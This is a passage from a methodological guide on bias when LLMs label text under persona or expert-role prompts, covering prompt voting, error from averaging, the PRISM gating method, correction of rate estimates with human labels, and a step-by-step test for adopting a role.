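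All three reduced the harm from names and favourite colours in the two largest models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, without losing the benefit of expert roles. Across all nine models, however, they did not improve robustness and made expert roles less useful. The revision methods also made accuracy follow a persona's stated knowledge less closely, probably because the first answer anchored the revised one. A simpler option for labelling is for the forum to send each post to the model in a separate call with a neutral prompt, and keep the personality for conversations with users.

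### Fixing the prompt and reporting several

Choosing the prompt before seeing the results prevents a researcher from picking a convenient one afterwards. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the models, prompts and settings in advance and reporting the results for all of them. Doing so takes very little effort, but it doesn't reduce honest error, because the 31% error rate applies even to a researcher who never looked at an alternative.

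A researcher can first test candidate prompts on a small set of human labels, though the most accurate candidate may not give the least biased result. Baumann and colleagues found that picking the best-performing model for each hypothesis lowered the risk of a wrong conclusion by about 4 percentage points, compared with always using GPT-4o. Stolwijk and colleagues found no significant link across their concepts between a model's F1 score and the bias in their final result. For one concept, rationality, the combinations with higher F1 scores were more biased. F1 counts mistakes regardless of which group they fall in, so it would not reveal the problem in the example of the 100 harmless posts.

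Reporting results from several prompts shows readers how much the conclusion depends on the choice of prompt. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of bias in socially sensitive labelling, found that a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning and one emphasising safety would lead to very different conclusions about the same data, although a researcher could justify either. It advises comparing at least two combinations of model and prompt before estimating how common something is.

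Agreement between prompts can still be misleading. Stolwijk and colleagues compared replies to satirical and non-satirical news videos. The human labels showed no significant relationship between satire and rationality, but every combination of model and prompt showed a positive one, and most differed significantly from the human result. A researcher who reported every combination would have presented a consistent finding that the human labels didn't support.

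### Voting across prompts

A researcher can label every post with several prompts and keep the most common label, instead of reporting each prompt separately. Salinas and Morstatter did this with their tipping prompts and with prompts that asked for answers in different data formats, such as JSON and XML. The table compares the average accuracy of the individual prompts with the accuracy of their majority vote.

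| Model | Baseline | Formats, average | Formats, vote | Tips, average | Tips, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.8% | 43.2% | 48.5% | 47.7% | 51.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 57.7% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 55.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 65.0% | 63.4% | 69.3% | 60.4% | 60.9% |
| ChatGPT | 78.6% | 76.3% | 79.9% | 78.2% | 78.8% |

Voting across formats beat the best single format in every model. Part of the gain may arise because a vote can still produce a label when one format gives an invalid answer. Voting across tipping prompts helped Llama-2-70B much less. The vote's accuracy was 60.9%, still 4 points below the baseline with no mention of a tip, because the tipping prompts tended to cause the same mistakes.

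Voting also makes labels easier to reproduce. For *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 versions of a prompt that sorts questions by the kind of answer they expect, such as a person or a number. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% across versions. Labels from two single prompts agreed 71% of the time on average, while majority votes over ten prompts agreed about 95% of the time. Some of that agreement may come from shared prompts, since two sets of ten would have five prompts in common on average if Liu drew them at random from the same 20.

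Liu warns that a vote can also reinforce a consistent mistake. When models rated the truth of political claims on a six-point scale, they chose exactly the right rating only about 30% of the time, and rewording the prompt barely changed their accuracy.

#### What averaging can't remove

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, give a formula for the error left after averaging *k* estimates:

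expected squared error = bias² + *rV* + (1 − *r*)*V* ÷ *k*

Here *V* is the variance of a single estimate and *r* is the correlation between the errors of two estimates. Only the last term shrinks as *k* grows.

Suppose several prompts each estimate the share of toxic posts. They overestimate it by 5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points and a correlation of 0.25 between prompts. The expected squared error of one prompt is 25 + 4 + 12 = 41, so its typical error is 6.4 points. The 25 comes from the average overestimate, the 4 from variation the prompts share, and the 12 from variation specific to each prompt. Averaging ten prompts reduces only the last term, giving 25 + 4 + 1.2 = 30.2, or a typical error of 5.5 points. Even with an unlimited number of prompts, the typical error would be 5.4 points.

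A majority vote can strengthen a bias. If each of 11 prompts has an independent 60% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless post, the majority will flag it 75% of the time.

Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Nakamura and colleagues found that a majority vote across the models they tested raised agreement with individual human coders by 0.07 (Krippendorff's alpha). But Stolwijk and colleagues found that their 20 combinations of model and prompt all matched the human label on about 20% of replies. If each combination were 85% accurate and their errors were independent, all 20 would match it on only about 4%. On the remaining replies, the combinations agreed with each other more than with the human coders. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels with several model judges, therefore treats agreement between judges as a possible sign of shared bias as well as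 of a correct label.

#### Votes on contested labels

A majority vote on contested labels can remove the information a researcher needs. If 40% of people would call each of 100 posts toxic, a perfect majority vote labels none of them toxic. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of data annotation, argues that this practice treats disagreement as noise and silences minority views. Voting across viewpoint personas has the same problem. If some personas support a bill and others oppose it, the vote returns only the larger side's answer.

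One alternative is to keep a separate label for each viewpoint. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups human annotators who tend to agree and models each group's judgements. Across 40 data sets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, modelling the groups worked better than modelling each annotator separately.

A researcher can also ask the model directly what share of a group would call a post toxic. Amin and colleagues tested this on 120 online comments, each rated by at least 50 members of the group in question. One estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five group members' own labels. An average of so few labels is imprecise. If 40% of a group finds a comment toxic, the average of four members' yes-or-no answers has a typical error of 24 percentage points. Letting the model reason sometimes made its estimates worse, apparently because it began to apply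 a general definition of toxicity instead of predicting the group's answers. Human annotators also did better than the model in a test of sensitivity to differences between groups.

### Learning when to apply a role

Hu and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of expert roles without the losses by training a model to decide when a role would help. Their method, PRISM, adds an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be switched on or off. Training has five steps:

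1. The model writes questions suited to each of 12 personas.
2. It answers each question with and without the matching persona.
3. It compares the two answers in both orders. The persona's answer wins only if the model prefers it both times.
4. A small classifier, the gate, learns from these results to predict whether the persona will help with a given question. It uses the model's internal activity after the first layer.
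5. The adapter learns to reproduce the winning persona answers without the persona text in the prompt.

For each new question, the gate switches the adapter on if it predicts at least a 50% chance of a benefit. Otherwise the original model answers. The table gives average scores out of 100 across open-ended tasks, MMLU questions and refusals of harmful requests. "Ordinary fine-tuning" means an adapter that is always on.

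| Model | No expert role | Matched expert role | Ordinary fine-tuning | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8 | 72.2 | 70.0 | 73.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.9 | 71.4 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.3 | 70.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 49.1 | 49.6 | 47.1 | 50.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.5 | 44.9 | 48.5 | 50.6 |

PRISM offers little for labelling, although it had the highest average in every model. On MMLU, the task most like labelling, it never beat the original model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gate used the adapter for only about 6% of these questions, so PRISM kept its accuracy mainly by not applying a role. Leaving the role out of the prompt does the same thing without any training. In the two reasoning models, the gate sent more than 97% of all questions to the original model.

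The third step is also risky for labels with a correct answer, because the model judges its own answers and may choose a persona's answer that sounds more professional but is wrong. Hu and colleagues tested PRISM only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the method requires access to a model's weights, so it can't be used on closed models such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Correcting with human labels

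Human labels can reveal a bias that all the prompts share. The researcher has people label a random sample of posts, then subtracts the human flag rate from the model's flag rate on that sample. Subtracting this difference from the model's rate on all the posts gives a corrected estimate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a general version of this method and calls the measured error the rectifier.

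Suppose the model flags 36% of 10,000 posts, and people label a random sample of 500 of them:

| | Humans: toxic | Humans: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 130 | 50 | 180 |
| Model doesn't flag | 25 | 295 | 320 |
| Total | 155 | 345 | 500 |

In the sample, the model flags 36% and the humans flag 31%, so the model's rate is 5 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate for all the posts is 36% minus 5 percentage points, or 31%.

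The correction changes only the rate. The model still flags the same 3,600 posts, and a moderator still has to find out which are harmless.

#### Where the uncertainty comes from

A different sample of 500 posts might have given a difference of 3 or 7 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of the corrected estimate, which can be written as

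variance = *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + (*e* − *d*²) ÷ *m*

Here *p* is the model's flag rate, *n* is the number of posts without human labels (9,500), *m* is the number of posts in the human sample (500), *e* is the share of those 500 on which the model and the humans disagree (75, or 15%), and *d* is the 5-point difference. The two terms are 0.000024 and 0.000295. The square root of their sum is the standard error, 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 27.5% to 34.5%.

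More than 90% of the variance comes from the human sample, so labelling another 100,000 posts with the model would barely narrow the interval. Quadrupling the human sample would nearly halve it.

The 500 human labels alone would also give an estimate of 31%, with a standard error of 2.1 points. Adding the model's 9,500 labels improves the precision about as much as adding 170 human labels would. A version called PPI++ weights the model's labels by how useful they are, which lowers the standard error in this example to 1.6 points. Keeping the model's probabilities instead of only its final labels can also affect the precision, according to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026).

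*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It uses sensitivity, the share of toxic posts the model flags (130 of 155, or 83.9%), and specificity, the share of harmless posts it leaves alone (295 of 345, or 85.5%):

corrected rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This also gives 31%, but with a standard error of 2.4 points, which is larger than the standard error from the human labels alone. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples this estimator always has a higher variance than the simple subtraction.

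#### A new role needs a new correction

A persona that changes the model's flag rate also changes the size of the correction. With invented figures for two more prompts on the same posts:

| Prompt | Model's flag rate | Difference from humans in the sample | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 36% | +5 points | 31% |
| Strict moderator | 45% | +14 points | 31% |
| Tolerant moderator | 24% | −7 points | 31% |

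A researcher who applied the neutral prompt's 5-point correction to the strict moderator would report 40%. However, the researcher can reuse the 500 human labels, and only has to run the new persona on those posts and measure the new difference.

A large correction can still be precise. If the strict moderator flags all 155 posts that the humans flag and 70 others, the standard error is 1.6 points, slightly lower than with the neutral prompt. Mistakes in both directions widen the interval more than consistent over-flagging does.

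*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a reused correction can fail when a judge's error rates change. Fiedler had models grade the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B gave to MMLU-Pro questions. In biology, the judges distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better for Qwen than for Gemma. Applying the error rates measured on one model's answers to both models could make the more accurate model appear worse, with apparently high confidence. The experiment varied the model being graded, not the judge's persona, but a persona that changes a judge's error rates would create the same problem.

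Comparisons between groups need separate corrections too. In the bill example, the model falsely flagged only opponents. Subtracting the average excess of 5 points from both groups would lower the reported rates from 30% and 20% to 25% and 15%, but the false 10-point difference would remain. A researcher would need human labels from each group. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) demonstrates two software packages, ppi_py and dsl, that make such corrections in regressions.

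Baumann and colleagues tested corrections of this kind on their own hypotheses. Without correction, combining model labels with some human ones gave false positives in 30% to 38% of cases. One correction method lowered this to about the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, but it raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. When 1,000 human labels were available, using them alone gave the fewest wrong conclusions on average, about 20%. A small study may therefore do best to spend its labelling budget on human labels alone.

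All these methods treat the human labels as correct, so when people disagree about a label, the human labelers must come from the group whose judgement the researcher wants to estimate.

### Testing a role before using it

A team that wants to add "You are an expert in content moderation" to its prompt can test it as follows.

1. Write down what the role should improve and how large an improvement would justify keeping it. For a viewpoint role, name the group whose labels it should match.
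2. Draw 500 posts at random from the ones the model will label in practice, and have people label them using written criteria. Use other posts to develop the prompts.
3. Prepare eight prompts that all state the same criteria: a neutral prompt, three rewordings of it, one with filler text as long as the role, the role itself, and two rewordings of the role. Run each prompt twice on every post, in mixed order. That makes 8,000 labels, fewer than labelling 10,000 posts once.
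4. Compare the labels post by post. If the role changes no more labels than the rewordings and the filler do, after allowing for differences between identical runs, there is no sign that its meaning matters.
5. Compare the role and the neutral prompt with the human labels, separately for toxic and harmless posts. If the role only makes the model flag more or less, adjust the threshold outside the model instead. If 50 labels change between right and wrong, the role needs a net gain of at least 14 correct labels, or 2.8 percentage points, to be statistically significant. A team that cares about smaller gains needs a larger sample.
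6. If people will use the model's confidence to choose which posts to review, ask for it in the same words under each prompt and check its calibration.
7. Keep the role only if it meets the standard set in the first step under all three of its wordings. Then measure the correction for the exact prompt that will go into use, and repeat the test when the model, the prompt or the mix of posts changes.
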